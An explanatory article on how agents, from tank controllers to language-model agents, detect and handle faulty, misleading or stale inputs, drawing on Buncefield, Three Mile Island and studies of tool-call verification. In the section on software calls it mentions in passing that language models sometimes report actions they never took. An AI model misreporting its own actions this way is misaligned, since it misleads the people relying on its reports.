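# Sensor failure, stale data and drifting world models: how agents can detect and handle wrong inputs

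## Inputs that are wrong by accident

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out, such as a thermostat, an autopilot, a warehouse robot, or a language model that calls programs and reads what they return. Few agents have direct access to the facts they act on, so they infer them from instruments, messages, stored records and predictions. What they infer can be wrong without anyone meaning harm, as when ice blocks a tube, a cable works loose or a database returns yesterday's figure. Often no error message appears, because the wrong value has the right format and lies within the usual range. Engineers call this a silent fault.

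### The loop

A sensor turns part of the world's state into a reading, and a link carries the reading to the agent (measurements sent this way are called telemetry). The agent combines the reading with what it already believed to form a state estimate, its best guess at the current state of the world. It acts on the estimate, the action changes the world, and the next reading reflects the change.

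An error can enter at any point on this path. The sensor may misread, or the link may delay or lose the reading. The agent's world model, which it uses to predict how the world changes, may describe the plant as it was before it aged. A valve may fail to close on command while the agent continues as if it had closed. A wrong estimate then leads to a wrong action, and because the path is a loop, the same faulty sensor measures the result.

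This situation is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) uses this framework to study simulated cars and robots whose sensors fail. The world moves to a new state s<sub>t</sub> with probability T(s<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t−1</sub>, a<sub>t−1</sub>), which depends on the previous state and the agent's last action. The new state produces an observation x, drawn from a distribution O. The agent receives only x, so it can't check its estimate of the state against the truth. It can only compare readings with other readings and with its own predictions. A broken sensor changes O, while a change in how the world behaves changes T, and a single odd reading could have either cause. In the paper's experiments, nobody tells the agent that a sensor has failed, and this is usually the case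 outside the laboratory too.

The same description applies to language-model agents, with the reading replaced by a tool result (whatever a program, database or search engine returns). Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that an integrity check can confirm that a stored item is intact, but the item may still be false, because its correctness depends on where it came from and what it means.

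Accidentally wrong inputs involve two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process, such as the jitter in each reading of a level gauge, and more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Uncertainty about whether the gauge reads 3 cm low is epistemic, and one good dipstick measurement would largely remove it.

"Failure", "error" and "fault" also have fixed meanings here, taken from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or presumed cause of the error. An undetected error is called latent.

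### A tank that overflows while the display looks normal

Suppose an agent is filling a tank. The level starts at 200 cm and rises 1 cm a minute, and the tank overflows at 300 cm. A sensor reports the level once a minute, with a random error whose standard deviation is 1 cm, so about two readings in three fall within 1 cm of the true level. The agent's rule is to close the valve when the reading reaches 280 cm, which leaves 20 cm, or 20 minutes, to spare.

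Forty minutes in, the sensor sticks at 240 cm. Each minute, the agent reads 240, finds it below 280 and leaves the valve open. The reading was correct when it first appeared, and it still looks plausible because it is within the tank's range and consistent with the reading before it. An hour after the sensor sticks, the tank overflows while the display still shows 240 cm. In the terms above, the jammed sensor is the fault, the 240 in the agent's memory is the error, and the spill is the failure.

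The fault can show only in the sequence of readings. A healthy sensor's readings would have jittered by a centimetre or so and risen 10 cm in ten minutes. This agent looks only at the latest value, so it cannot detect that the jitter and the rise are missing.

Something very close to this happened at the Buncefield oil depot, north-west of London, on 11 December 2005. *Buncefield*, the report British regulators published as the Competent Authority after the criminal trial, gives the times. Petrol had been flowing into Tank 912 since 18:50 the evening before. At 03:05 the level display froze while the tank kept filling. The control room relied on the gauge's three alarms, set at successively higher levels, but all three depended on the frozen reading, so none could sound. A separate high-level switch that should have closed the valves was not working. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the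 roof vents. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded, shortly after 06:00. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody.

In this common type of gauge, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, a displacer sits on the surface of the liquid and hangs by a wire from a measuring drum. Worn or misaligned gears can make the device stiff, and the wire can fail to wind correctly. This gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes cleared the fault by raising the gauge to the top and letting it settle again, but nobody properly established why it stuck.

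### How a fault looks to the receiver

A stuck value is one of several patterns that a receiver may meet. The table applies each of them to the tank.

| Fault | What arrives | Effect on the tank | Does it announce itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck value | The same number again and again | The reading never reaches 280 and the tank overflows | No, though the usual jitter disappears |
| Constant bias | Readings that are all off by the same amount | A sensor that reads 20 cm low shows 280 when the liquid is at the brim | No |
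| Sensor drift | An error that grows slowly | A sensor that loses 0.2 cm a minute from the start also shows 280 at the brim | No; each minute's loss is a fifth of the ordinary random error |
| Excess noise | Readings that scatter widely | With a standard deviation of 10 cm, the agent will more often than not stop at least 10 cm early | Usually, to a receiver that looks at several readings together |
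| Dropout | Nothing | The agent has no current level | Yes, unless software fills the gap |
| Delay | A correct value that is out of date | With readings 20 minutes old, the valve closes at the brim | Only if the reading carries a reliable time |
| Correct reading of the wrong quantity | An accurate value of something else | A pressure sensor scaled for water shows 225 cm when a liquid three-quarters as dense stands at 300 cm | No; the sensor passes every test of its own accuracy |

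The last row covers some of the most deceptive cases. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, an indicator light showed the signal sent to a valve, not the valve's position.

Published classifications group these faults differently. *Tureis* (2026), a study of smart-home devices, separates fail-stop faults, which shut the sensor down, from faults that only generate incorrect data. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) sorts faults into value, timing and availability, and puts the stuck sensor under availability along with missing data. This grouping is useful because a stuck sensor keeps sending numbers but no longer provides information.

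Software can also turn one pattern into another. A common way to fill a gap in a series is to repeat the last value until a new one arrives. Windmann and colleagues do this, and document it, when they prepare an air-pollution series with gaps of up to 24 hours. The repair hides the dropout, so a receiver that doesn't know about it could mistake a day of missing data for a sensor that froze for a day. Drift can also end up looking like a different fault. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) notes that a constant offset may be left over from drift during earlier recordings.

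Sensor faults can also be classified by cause. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, group the faults of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) under hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. Repairing a sensor requires knowing the cause, but the agent starts from a symptom that can have many causes. In aircraft, according to *Fault Detection and Classification of Aerospace Sensors* (2022), ice or rain can clog the tube that measures airspeed, and the vanes that measure the angle of the airflow can stick. *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019) names calibration errors as probably the key source of bias and drift.

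Faults also differ in how long they last. A permanent fault is still there when the technician arrives, but an intermittent one, like that of the Buncefield gauge, may have vanished by then. *Murphy Was an Optimist*, a set of slides by the Honeywell engineer Driscoll, puts the share of field failures that are transient at 90%. After such a failure, the unit passes its retest and the manufacturer never sees it.

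Which sensor fault does the most damage depends on the forecasting task. Windmann and colleagues gave seven forecasting models faulty histories of data from an electricity transformer. When the models had to predict all seven measured channels 96 hours ahead, a stuck sensor was the worst fault for five of them. When they had to predict only the oil temperature, the worst fault for every model was one that distorted values, such as noise or a shrinking of the signal's swings. For one simple linear model predicting oil temperature six hours ahead, the worst fault raised the mean squared error from 0.018 to 0.112, an increase that could not be predicted from the model's accuracy on clean data.

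### Accidents and attacks

Someone can also cause a wrong reading on purpose. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham describe designing for a hostile opponent as programming a machine whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They contrast this with the more common problem of programming Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by accident.

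The difference matters because an attacker can choose errors that pass the checks. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues describe how an attacker on an industrial control system can stay hidden by following the system's expected behaviour closely and injecting just enough false information at each step. On the tank, the attacker would supply a reading that still rises and jitters, but rises a little too slowly. A jammed float usually produces a flat line instead. A plausibility check, which tests whether a value and its recent changes are physically believable, therefore catches many accidental errors that a competent attacker would avoid.

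Independent sensors also protect better against accidental faults than against attackers. Suppose each of two level sensors has a silent fault on one filling in a thousand, and the faults are unrelated. Both will be faulty on about one filling in a million, and even then they will agree only if they are wrong by similar amounts. An attacker who can alter both signals can make them match.

This arithmetic fails when the faults share a cause. Avižienis and colleagues give the example of a burst of electromagnetic radiation, which can produce errors in several components at once. It also fails when one safeguard is already broken and nobody knows. The high-level switch at Buncefield needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. Staff from the contractor, which also maintained the gauge, apparently took the padlock for an anti-tamper device and did not fit it, so the backup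 was already useless when the gauge stuck that night.

An accidental fault can look like deliberate sabotage. Driscoll describes a fault on 13 May 2008, during fuelling of a Space Shuttle, which had four control computers so that the majority could outvote a faulty one. One computer disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later only two still agreed, and during troubleshooting those two disagreed as well. All four computers were healthy. A diode had cracked in a separate box that sent them messages, and the crack made it behave like a capacitor, which weakened the first bits of each message. Some receivers registered those bits and others did not, depending on small differences in their thresholds, so the computers reached different conclusions. Driscoll argues that designers dismiss such faults too readily. A typical designer halfway through a career has under 5,000 hours of hands-on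 experience with the system, while safety requirements commonly allow one failure in 10 million to a billion hours.

Detecting an anomaly does not identify its cause. According to *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020), a paper on industrial control systems, most methods for detecting sensor attacks cannot distinguish an attack from a faulty measurement.

### Three jobs and two kinds of mistake

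To handle wrong inputs, an agent has to detect that something is wrong, isolate the component responsible, and respond. Engineers call this fault detection, isolation and recovery. If the tank had a flow meter as well as a level sensor, the agent could detect a fault when the meter showed a steady inflow but the level reading stayed flat. Isolating the fault is harder, because either instrument could be broken or the tank could be leaking. The agent might respond by closing the valve while someone finds the cause.

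Each job can succeed while another fails. Later versions of the Buncefield gauging system could raise an alarm when the level did not match the filling data. That might have been enough to detect the fault, but the depot's version lacked the function. Its supervisors also could not see the pipeline flow directly, and did not know that the rate rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. They had noticed the gauge sticking before and had responded to it, but never isolated the cause. Possenti and colleagues observe that, in vehicles, software that blends several sensors can mask a degraded one without identifying it.

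Wang and colleagues found that language-model agents can detect an error without correcting it. They used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs, most of which had gone wrong through bad decisions or fabricated facts rather than bad readings. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error was on record before the failure. A deviation was flagged in 31%, but the response did not remove the wrong state in any run.

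An agent checking for faults can raise a false alarm when there is no fault, or fail to report a real one, which is called a missed detection. Suppose the tank agent knows exactly what the level should be each minute, and raises an alarm when the reading differs from it by more than a set threshold. The false-alarm column below assumes a healthy sensor with normally distributed errors, and the next column assumes a sensor with a constant bias of 3 cm.

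| Threshold | False alarms, on average | Chance that one reading misses a 3 cm bias | Time to notice a stuck sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | One every 22 minutes | 16% | About 2 minutes |
| 3 cm | One every 6 hours | 50% | About 3 minutes |
| 4 cm | One every 11 days | 84% | About 4 minutes |

Healthy and faulty readings overlap, so a stricter threshold misses fewer faults but raises more false alarms. The size of this tradeoff depends on the fault. When a sensor is stuck and its error grows by a centimetre every minute, the loosest threshold detects the fault only two minutes later than the strictest. When the fault is a small constant bias, using the loosest threshold loses most of the power to detect it.

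An agent can reduce both mistakes together by using more information, as filters and statistical tests do. Averaging four readings, after allowing for the expected rise, halves the random error if the readings' errors are independent. A 1.5 cm threshold on that average gives false alarms at the same rate per test as the 3 cm threshold did on a single reading, and it misses the 3 cm bias about once in 740 tests. However, the agent must wait for four readings while the tank keeps filling.

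## Finding out what each signal really measures

A sensor can work perfectly and still mislead, because the agent usually needs to infer something else from the quantity it measures, and that inference holds only under certain conditions. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, two such inferences failed at the same time, and operators reading instruments that worked let the water fall below the top of a reactor core.

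### The light and the level

The plant's second reactor was running at 97% power when, just after 4 a.m., the pumps feeding its steam generators stopped. The steam generators carry heat away from the water that circulates through the reactor, so this water heated up, expanded and rose into the pressurizer, a tank on the cooling circuit that holds water with a cushion of steam above it. A relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opened at 2,255 pounds per square inch (psi), as it should have, and the reactor shut itself down. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen to 2,205 psi and the valve should have closed, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

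The control panel had a light for this valve. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The light registered that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut.

They also misread the pressurizer level. Normally the whole circuit is full of liquid, and its only steam is the cushion at the top of the pressurizer. As long as this is true, the level in that one tank is a good gauge of the water in the entire circuit, because it falls when water leaks out and rises when pumps add more. A leak at the top of the pressurizer undermines the gauge in four steps:

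1. Steam escapes through the valve, and the pressure falls throughout the circuit.
2. Water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure is lower. After about five and a half minutes, the boiling point had come down to the temperature of the coolant, and steam bubbles began to form in the reactor circuit.
3. Steam takes up more room than the water it came from, so the bubbles pushed liquid out of the reactor and into the pressurizer.
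4. The pressurizer level rose while the total amount of water fell.

The operators had learned in training to fear a rising water level in the pressurizer. If the pressurizer fills completely, the circuit "goes solid", meaning that no steam cushion remains. The pressure then becomes hard to control, and a surge may damage equipment. Two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure had automatically started the emergency pumps, which injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. About two and a half minutes later, an operator shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The crew then began draining water from the circuit.

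In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons escaped through the valve and the drain line, an average of 320 gallons a minute. This was over a third of what the circuit held. The full emergency flow would have been three times the rate of loss, but the reduced flow was less than a third of it. The President's Commission concluded that if the operators had left the injection alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

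A third inference failed in the same few minutes. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that the emergency pumps for the steam generators were running, but a closed valve on each of the two lines kept the water from reaching the generators. Two lights on the panel showed that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one of them, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. Eight minutes passed before anyone opened the valves. The delay made no significant difference to the outcome, but it added to the confusion.

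### The evidence against the light

The operators had other readings that contradicted their picture of the plant.

| When | Evidence | What it pointed to | What the operators made of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the second minute | Pressure fell while the pressurizer level rose | Loss of coolant | They acted on the level |
| First two hours | The drain pipe below the relief valve was hot | An open relief valve | They put it down to an old leak and leftover heat |
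| 4:11 | An alarm for high water in the sump of the reactor building | A leak or break | They did not know where the water came from, and later stopped the sump pumps |
| 4:20 | More neutrons than normal in the core | Steam displacing water around the fuel | They did not recognise the sign |
| After 5:00 | The main coolant pumps shook violently | Steam passing through the pumps | They feared damage and shut down all four by 5:41 |

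The pipe temperature was the most direct evidence. One emergency procedure gave 200°F (93°C) as the sign of an open relief valve, and another required operators to close the block valve, a backup, when the pipe reached 130°F. But the relief valve or one of its neighbours had been leaking slightly for some time, so the pipe normally ran hot. The shift supervisor testified that he remembered readings just over 200°F from before the accident, and that he found about 198°F when he checked the logs afterwards. The crew had got used to readings close to one limit and far above the other. During the accident the supervisor saw about 230°F, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. He reasoned that the valve had just opened briefly and that the pipe would take a while to cool.

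That was a reasonable explanation for a single reading. But a pipe warmed by a brief release should keep getting cooler, so an hour of high readings should have counted against the explanation.

Anyone comparing the coolant's pressure and temperature with a steam table could have seen that the circuit no longer held only liquid, so the pressurizer level no longer measured the total amount of water. According to the chronology attached to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), the hottest coolant was at 611°F and 2,147 psi fifteen seconds into the accident, about 35 degrees below boiling. At six minutes it was at 584°F and 1,350 psi, almost exactly at boiling. Between 20 minutes and an hour, the circuit settled at about 550°F and 1,015 psi, still at boiling.

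The control room made such a comparison hard. The President's Commission found that over 100 alarms went off in the early stages and that operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Several instruments went off the top or bottom of their scales, and some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The alarm printer jammed at one point and ran more than an hour behind events, so even a correct entry described an earlier state of the plant.

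Some people did notice the contradiction. The plant's superintendent of technical support, who arrived at about 4:45, later testified that he had never seen the level go so high while the pressure was low. Around 6:00, during a conference call, the manufacturer's representative asked whether the block valve was shut. The operators shut it at 6:22, and the pressure began to rise. It's still unclear who deserves credit for the decision. One operator testified that a supervisor from the next shift had suggested shutting the valve, and also that the crew couldn't think of anything else to do.

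Closing the block valve was also a good test of the light. If the relief valve had been shut, closing a second valve in the same line would have changed little. Instead, the pressure recovered, which showed that the line had been open.

### The same fault at Davis-Besse, eighteen months earlier

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. According to the NRC's *Precursor Description and Data*, a false signal cut off the water to one steam generator. The relief valve, whose control circuit was missing a relay, opened and closed nine times and then failed open. The operator shut down the reactor, and within six minutes the coolant was at its boiling point and the pressurizer level rose to its maximum. According to another NRC account, the pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 psi in about 21 minutes.

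The crew turned off the emergency injection, as the Three Mile Island crew later would. Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, recalls in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that all five licensed operators involved either did it or agreed with it. Even after they understood why the level had gone off the scale, they were reluctant to restart the pumps. They recovered because they worked out that the relief valve was open, and they closed the block valve after about 20 minutes according to the President's Commission, or about 25 according to the NRC.

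The two accidents differed in how long the valve stayed open and in how much heat the core was producing. A reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown, and the amount depends on the power it was running at. Davis-Besse had been running at only 9% power, so its crew had far less heat to remove, which gave them time to work out correctly what was wrong. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that at full power it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered.

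Derivan blames the training for both crews' mistake. Babcock & Wilcox trained operators for leaks from the water-filled part of the circuit, where pressure and level fall together. In such a leak, a rising level means that the water is coming back, and cutting the injection is right. In his account, neither Babcock & Wilcox nor its competitor Westinghouse understood what happens when the leak is in the steam space. Babcock & Wilcox would even fail an operator in a certification exam for not following the rule on injection. Derivan cites a company memo written in November 1977, after the Davis-Besse event, in which the author still assumed that pressure and level would move in the same direction.

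Derivan has a personal stake in this, and he goes further than the President's Commission, which faulted the operators' decisions as well as their training. But by his count, about a dozen operators at two plants made the same choice from the same rule, which looks much more like a bad rule than a dozen lapses of attention. The Commission also found that the manufacturer and the NRC had both investigated Davis-Besse, but neither had told other plants what operators should do.

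### What the regulator changed

Eight days after the accident, in Bulletin 79-05A, the NRC ordered plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors to instruct their operators to examine pressure and other indications rather than rely on the pressurizer level alone. On 14 April, the NRC's *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979) gave plants with Westinghouse reactors a more general rule that operators should not make decisions "based solely on a single plant parameter indication" when confirming indications are available.

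The second bulletin also turned this principle into specific instructions. Each plant had to write down which readings would reveal an open relief valve. The NRC suggested the temperature of the discharge pipe, the valve position indication, and the temperature or pressure of the tank the pipe empties into. If the valve stayed open after the pressure fell below the point at which it should have closed, operators had to close the block valve by hand. If low pressure had started emergency injection, the NRC let operators stop it in only two cases. In the first, both pumps of a separate low-pressure injection system had delivered a steady flow for at least 20 minutes. In the second, emergency injection had run for 20 minutes and the coolant was at least 50°F below its boiling point at the current pressure, which was the comparison missing at Three Mile Island. If the coolant later came closer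 to boiling than that, operators had to restart the injection.

A second signal helps only if it is still informative during the fault it is supposed to confirm. Some Westinghouse plants started emergency injection automatically only when the pressurizer level and the pressure were both low. In a leak from the steam space, the level stays high, so this requirement could have kept the pumps off when the reactor needed them. The NRC also instructed these plants to set the level part of the logic permanently to "low", so that low pressure alone would start the injection.

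### A signal inventory

These failures suggest a procedure that designers can carry out before an agent starts work. For each signal that the agent uses, they write down four things:

1. the quantity that the instrument physically senses, or the event that produces the message;
2. the inference from that quantity to the state the agent cares about;
3. the conditions under which the inference fails;
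4. at least one other reading that does not fail under the same conditions.

The third entry is the hardest to fill in. It helps to assume that the signal looks exactly as it should but the inference is false, and then ask how that could have happened. For the valve light, it takes a few seconds to answer that the power went off and the valve stuck.

| Signal | What produces it | Inference | What breaks the inference | A check that does not share the weakness |
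|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief-valve light | Power to the valve goes off | The valve is closed | The valve sticks | Pressure in the tank that receives the discharge |
| Pressurizer level | Height of water in one tank | The whole circuit is full | Steam elsewhere in the circuit | Coolant temperature compared with the boiling point at the current pressure |
| Emergency pumps running | The pumps turn | Water reaches the steam generators | A closed valve further along | Water level in the steam generators |
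| A software call returns "success" | A server replies that it has handled the request | The record is now as intended | The server wrote only part of it, or has queued the work for later | A separate read of the record, field by field |
| A software call times out | No reply arrives within the time limit | The action did not happen | The action happened and the reply was late or lost | The same read, after a pause |

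The designers should test the last column against the one before it. A second lamp on the valve's power circuit would not help, because it would agree with the first lamp whether or not the valve had stuck. The three alarms at Buncefield also fail this test, because they all took their readings from the same gauge.

The checks are also signals, so they need their own rows. The temperature of the drain pipe does not depend on the valve's electrical circuit, but a slight leak can heat the pipe for months. The receiving tank is better evidence against a slight leak. At Three Mile Island, its safety disc burst 15 minutes into the accident, which such a leak would not easily explain. A designer can stop adding rows when the remaining shared failures are rare enough, given the harm they could do.

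An inventory contains only the failures that someone has thought of. If Babcock & Wilcox had written one in early 1977, its engineers would probably have left out the condition that breaks the level gauge, because they did not yet understand it. After Davis-Besse, they knew enough to add it. An inventory therefore needs an update after every near miss.

### When a software call returns "success"

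The valve light has a close counterpart in software. A language-model agent that asks a server to update an invoice receives a reply about the request, and from this it infers the state of the invoice. (The agent's own statement that it made the call is weaker evidence still, since models sometimes report actions they never took.)

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, set this out formally. An action *a* takes the world from state *S* to state *S′*, and the tool returns a response *r*. They call the tool atomic if *r* faithfully describes the change from *S* to *S′*, so that the action either visibly succeeds or visibly fails. Many real tools aren't atomic, and the paper describes four ways in which the response and the effect can come apart:

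- **Timeout after dispatch.** The server carries out the action, but the agent stops waiting before the reply arrives.
- **Delayed visibility.** The action succeeds, but a read straight afterwards returns the old state. This happens in databases that keep several copies and take time to update them all.
- **Partial success.** The server completes only some of the steps and may still return the code for success.
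- **Stale conflict.** Another program has changed the record since the agent last read it, so the action fails.

Partial success is most like the stuck valve, since the signal looks fine but the effect is missing or incomplete. A timeout after dispatch is the reverse, since the action has taken effect but the agent sees an error. The agent's natural response is to try again, which charges the customer twice if the action was a payment.

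The remedy Mansoor and colleagues propose is a wrapper, a layer of code between the model and its tools, which works as follows:

1. It sends the action with an idempotency key, a label that stays the same for every attempt at the same operation. A server that supports such keys carries out the operation at most once, however many copies of the request arrive.
2. If the reply is a clear success or a definite failure, the wrapper passes it on.
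3. If the reply is ambiguous, as with a timeout, the wrapper waits and then checks the postcondition, a statement of what must be true if the action worked. The check only reads, so repeating it is safe.
4. If the postcondition is true, the wrapper reports success and does not retry. If it is false, it sends the action again with the same key. If the check is inconclusive, it may wait and check again, up to a fixed limit.

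The postcondition has to cover the whole intended effect. For the invoice, the row must exist, and its invoice number and amount must match the request. Checking only that the row exists would let a half-written row pass. Someone who knows the task has to write the postcondition, because software can't derive it from the call alone. The key is calculated partly from a time interval, so a program that recalculated it for a late retry could get a different key and lose the protection.

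As published, the algorithm's second step accepts a reply of "success" without checking the postcondition, so it also accepts a partial write that returns the success code. This is the same mistake as with the valve light. An agent that needs protection against false successes has to check the postcondition after reported successes too, at least for actions where a mistake would be serious.

### How much checking before a retry helped

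Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper on simulated tools with two tasks. In one, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to update an invoice row, create a matching record and mark it as recorded. The simulator injected the four kinds of fault at three levels. The probability of a timeout after dispatch, for example, was 5% at the low level, 20% at the medium and 35% at the high. Every agent used Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, and both methods faced the same sequences of faults. Each method ran 25 times per task and level, for a total of 300 runs across both methods. Each operation could be retried at most once.

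| Task and fault level | Task success, blind retry | Task success, wrapper | Runs with duplicates, blind retry | Runs with duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

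Duplicates fell in every setting. The paper calls all six reductions significant, but the p-values it reports for two of them, both on the customer task, are 0.0502 and 0.0622, above the usual 5% threshold. The difference in task success is significant only for the customer task at the high fault level. With 25 runs in each cell, one run changes a rate by four percentage points, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

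The final state is a poor measure of whether an agent worked safely. In the invoice task at the high fault level, the blind agent left the invoice correct in 96% of runs but duplicated a write in 76%. The measure of success for the customer task may also be incomplete, because the paper's formal condition tests the customer's status and activation time but not the number of welcome messages. This may be how the wrapped agent scored 100% even though a fifth of its runs at the high fault level contained duplicates.

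The baseline was also weak because its prompt told the agent to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. An agent without those instructions might have checked first. The wrapper added both the check and the key, so the main comparison can't separate their effects.

A smaller experiment, on the customer task at the medium level, gives some idea of the retry's effect. Blind retrying succeeded in about 58% of runs and produced duplicates in about 42%. An agent that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% and produced duplicates in 20%. The full method, which checked and then retried if necessary, did slightly worse, with 72% success and 28% duplicates. Mansoor and colleagues regard the two checking methods as comparable and attribute most of the gain to the check. A retry can repair a real failure, but it can also introduce a new error. For an action that does serious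 harm when repeated, such as a payment, these results suggest that checking and then reporting the problem is better than retrying automatically.

The checks may cause some of the wrapper's remaining duplicates. If a check reads a database copy that hasn't received the update yet, it finds the action missing and the wrapper sends it again. Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot prevent failures when the check reads outdated data. Waiting longer before the check or reading from the copy that receives writes first makes this less likely.

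## Keeping track of how old a reading is

A stale reading was correct when it was taken but no longer describes the present. For example, an agent gets one when it reads a database copy that is still waiting for an update. Plausibility checks rarely catch such a value, because it was once true. Its age can reveal that it is stale, but only if the system tracks that age.

### Age of information

The age of information is the time since the sensor took the newest reading that the agent has received. If that reading carries the timestamp u(t), its age at time t is

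Δ(t) = t − u(t).

*Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) surveys the research built on this definition. Plotted over time, the age forms a sawtooth. It grows by one minute every minute until a newer reading arrives, then drops to the time that reading spent in transit. A late message with an equal or older timestamp does not lower the age. *Distributed Linear Bandits for Freshness-Aware Preprocessing in MEC-Enabled Digital Twin Networks* (2026) specifies this rule for digital twins, which are software copies of physical systems.

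Age is different from delay. A link that carries one reading an hour and delivers it within a second has almost no delay, but the average age is half an hour. For the same average gap between readings, irregular gaps increase the average age. When delay is negligible, the average age is E[Y²]/(2E[Y]), where Y is the gap between readings and E stands for the average. Readings exactly ten minutes apart have an average age of five minutes. If the gaps are random and follow an exponential distribution with a ten-minute average, the average age is ten minutes, because long gaps take up more of the time.

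Sending readings more often seems the obvious remedy, but each one takes time to deliver, and readings that arrive at a busy link have to queue. Kaul, Yates and Gruteser (2012), in *Real-time status*, worked out the consequence for a link that delivers readings first come, first served, when both the gaps between readings and the delivery times are random and exponentially distributed:

average age = (1/μ)(1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ)).

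μ is the number of readings the link can deliver per minute when it is busy. The load ρ is the number sent per minute divided by μ, and it must be below 1 or the queue grows forever. Inside the brackets, the 1 represents the time to deliver one reading, 1/ρ the gap between readings, and the last term the wait in the queue. The table uses μ = 1, so a delivery takes one minute on average. Its last two columns use formulas from the survey for links that discard old readings.

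| Load ρ | Readings sent | Average age, first come first served | If a new reading replaces the one waiting | If a new reading also interrupts the one being delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | One every 5 minutes | 6.1 minutes | 6.0 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| 0.53 | One every 1.9 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 3.1 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| 0.9 | One every 1.1 minutes | 10.2 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

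When a link sends readings first come, first served, the load that keeps the agent's information freshest is about 0.53, which leaves the link idle 47% of the time. If the sensor sends nearly twice as often as this, the agent's information is almost three times as old, because each reading waits behind others that are already out of date.

Discarding the older readings removes most of this penalty, but interrupting a delivery to send a newer reading is risky. If every delivery takes exactly the same time and readings come too fast, most are interrupted before they arrive, and the age rises without limit. Discarding readings also removes part of the sequence that an agent needs to recognise a stuck sensor by its missing jitter, so the agent may have to collect the older readings later, when the link is less busy.

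Relaying a reading also adds to its age. *Age of Gossip in Ring Networks With Non-Poisson Updates* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of update timings, the age grows as the square root of n when updates pass from neighbour to neighbour round a ring of n nodes. Quadrupling the number of nodes in a large ring therefore roughly doubles the age.

### When a reading expires

Suppose the display for the tank in the earlier example shows 290 cm, the valve is open, and the reading is 20 minutes old. At 1 cm a minute, the true level would now be about 310 cm. The brim is at 300 cm, so the tank has been overflowing for ten minutes while the display shows 10 cm to spare.

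Adding the expected rise to the old reading corrects the estimate, but only if the rate is as expected. An expiry time protects against the worst plausible rate instead. Let x be the reading, L the brim, e an allowance for sensor error, r the fastest rise that the pumps and pipes permit, and d the time the valve takes to close. The agent can leave the valve open on the strength of this reading until its age reaches

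(L − x − e)/r − d.

The agent closes the valve at 280 cm, so the most dangerous reading at which it would keep filling is just under 280 cm. With 3 cm for error and two minutes to close the valve, that reading expires after 15 minutes at the normal inflow rate. If the inflow could jump by nearly two-thirds, as it did at Buncefield, the limit falls to about 8 minutes. At that faster rate, a reading of 200 cm would last 57 minutes.

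A shorter limit is safer but needlessly stops the filling more often. Suppose the sensor reports every minute and the link loses one reading in ten at random. A two-minute limit would then run out about every two hours, and an eight-minute limit about once in 200 years. Real losses tend to come in bursts, so the eight-minute limit would run out far more often than that, but a limit several times the reporting interval still avoids most needless stops.

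How fast a reading becomes outdated also depends on the process it measures. Yates and colleagues give a formula for the error in systems that follow a linear rule with random disturbances. In the simplest case, the system's deviation from its normal value is multiplied by a factor *a* each minute, and a new random disturbance with standard deviation σ is added. After 20 minutes without a reading, the typical error is 2.3σ if *a* is 0.9, 4.5σ if *a* is 1, and 14.5σ if *a* is 1.1. When *a* is 0.9, the error has almost stopped growing by then because the system tends to return to normal. When *a* is 1.1, the error grows exponentially, so an expiry time that suits a heated room could be dangerously long for an unstable aircraft.

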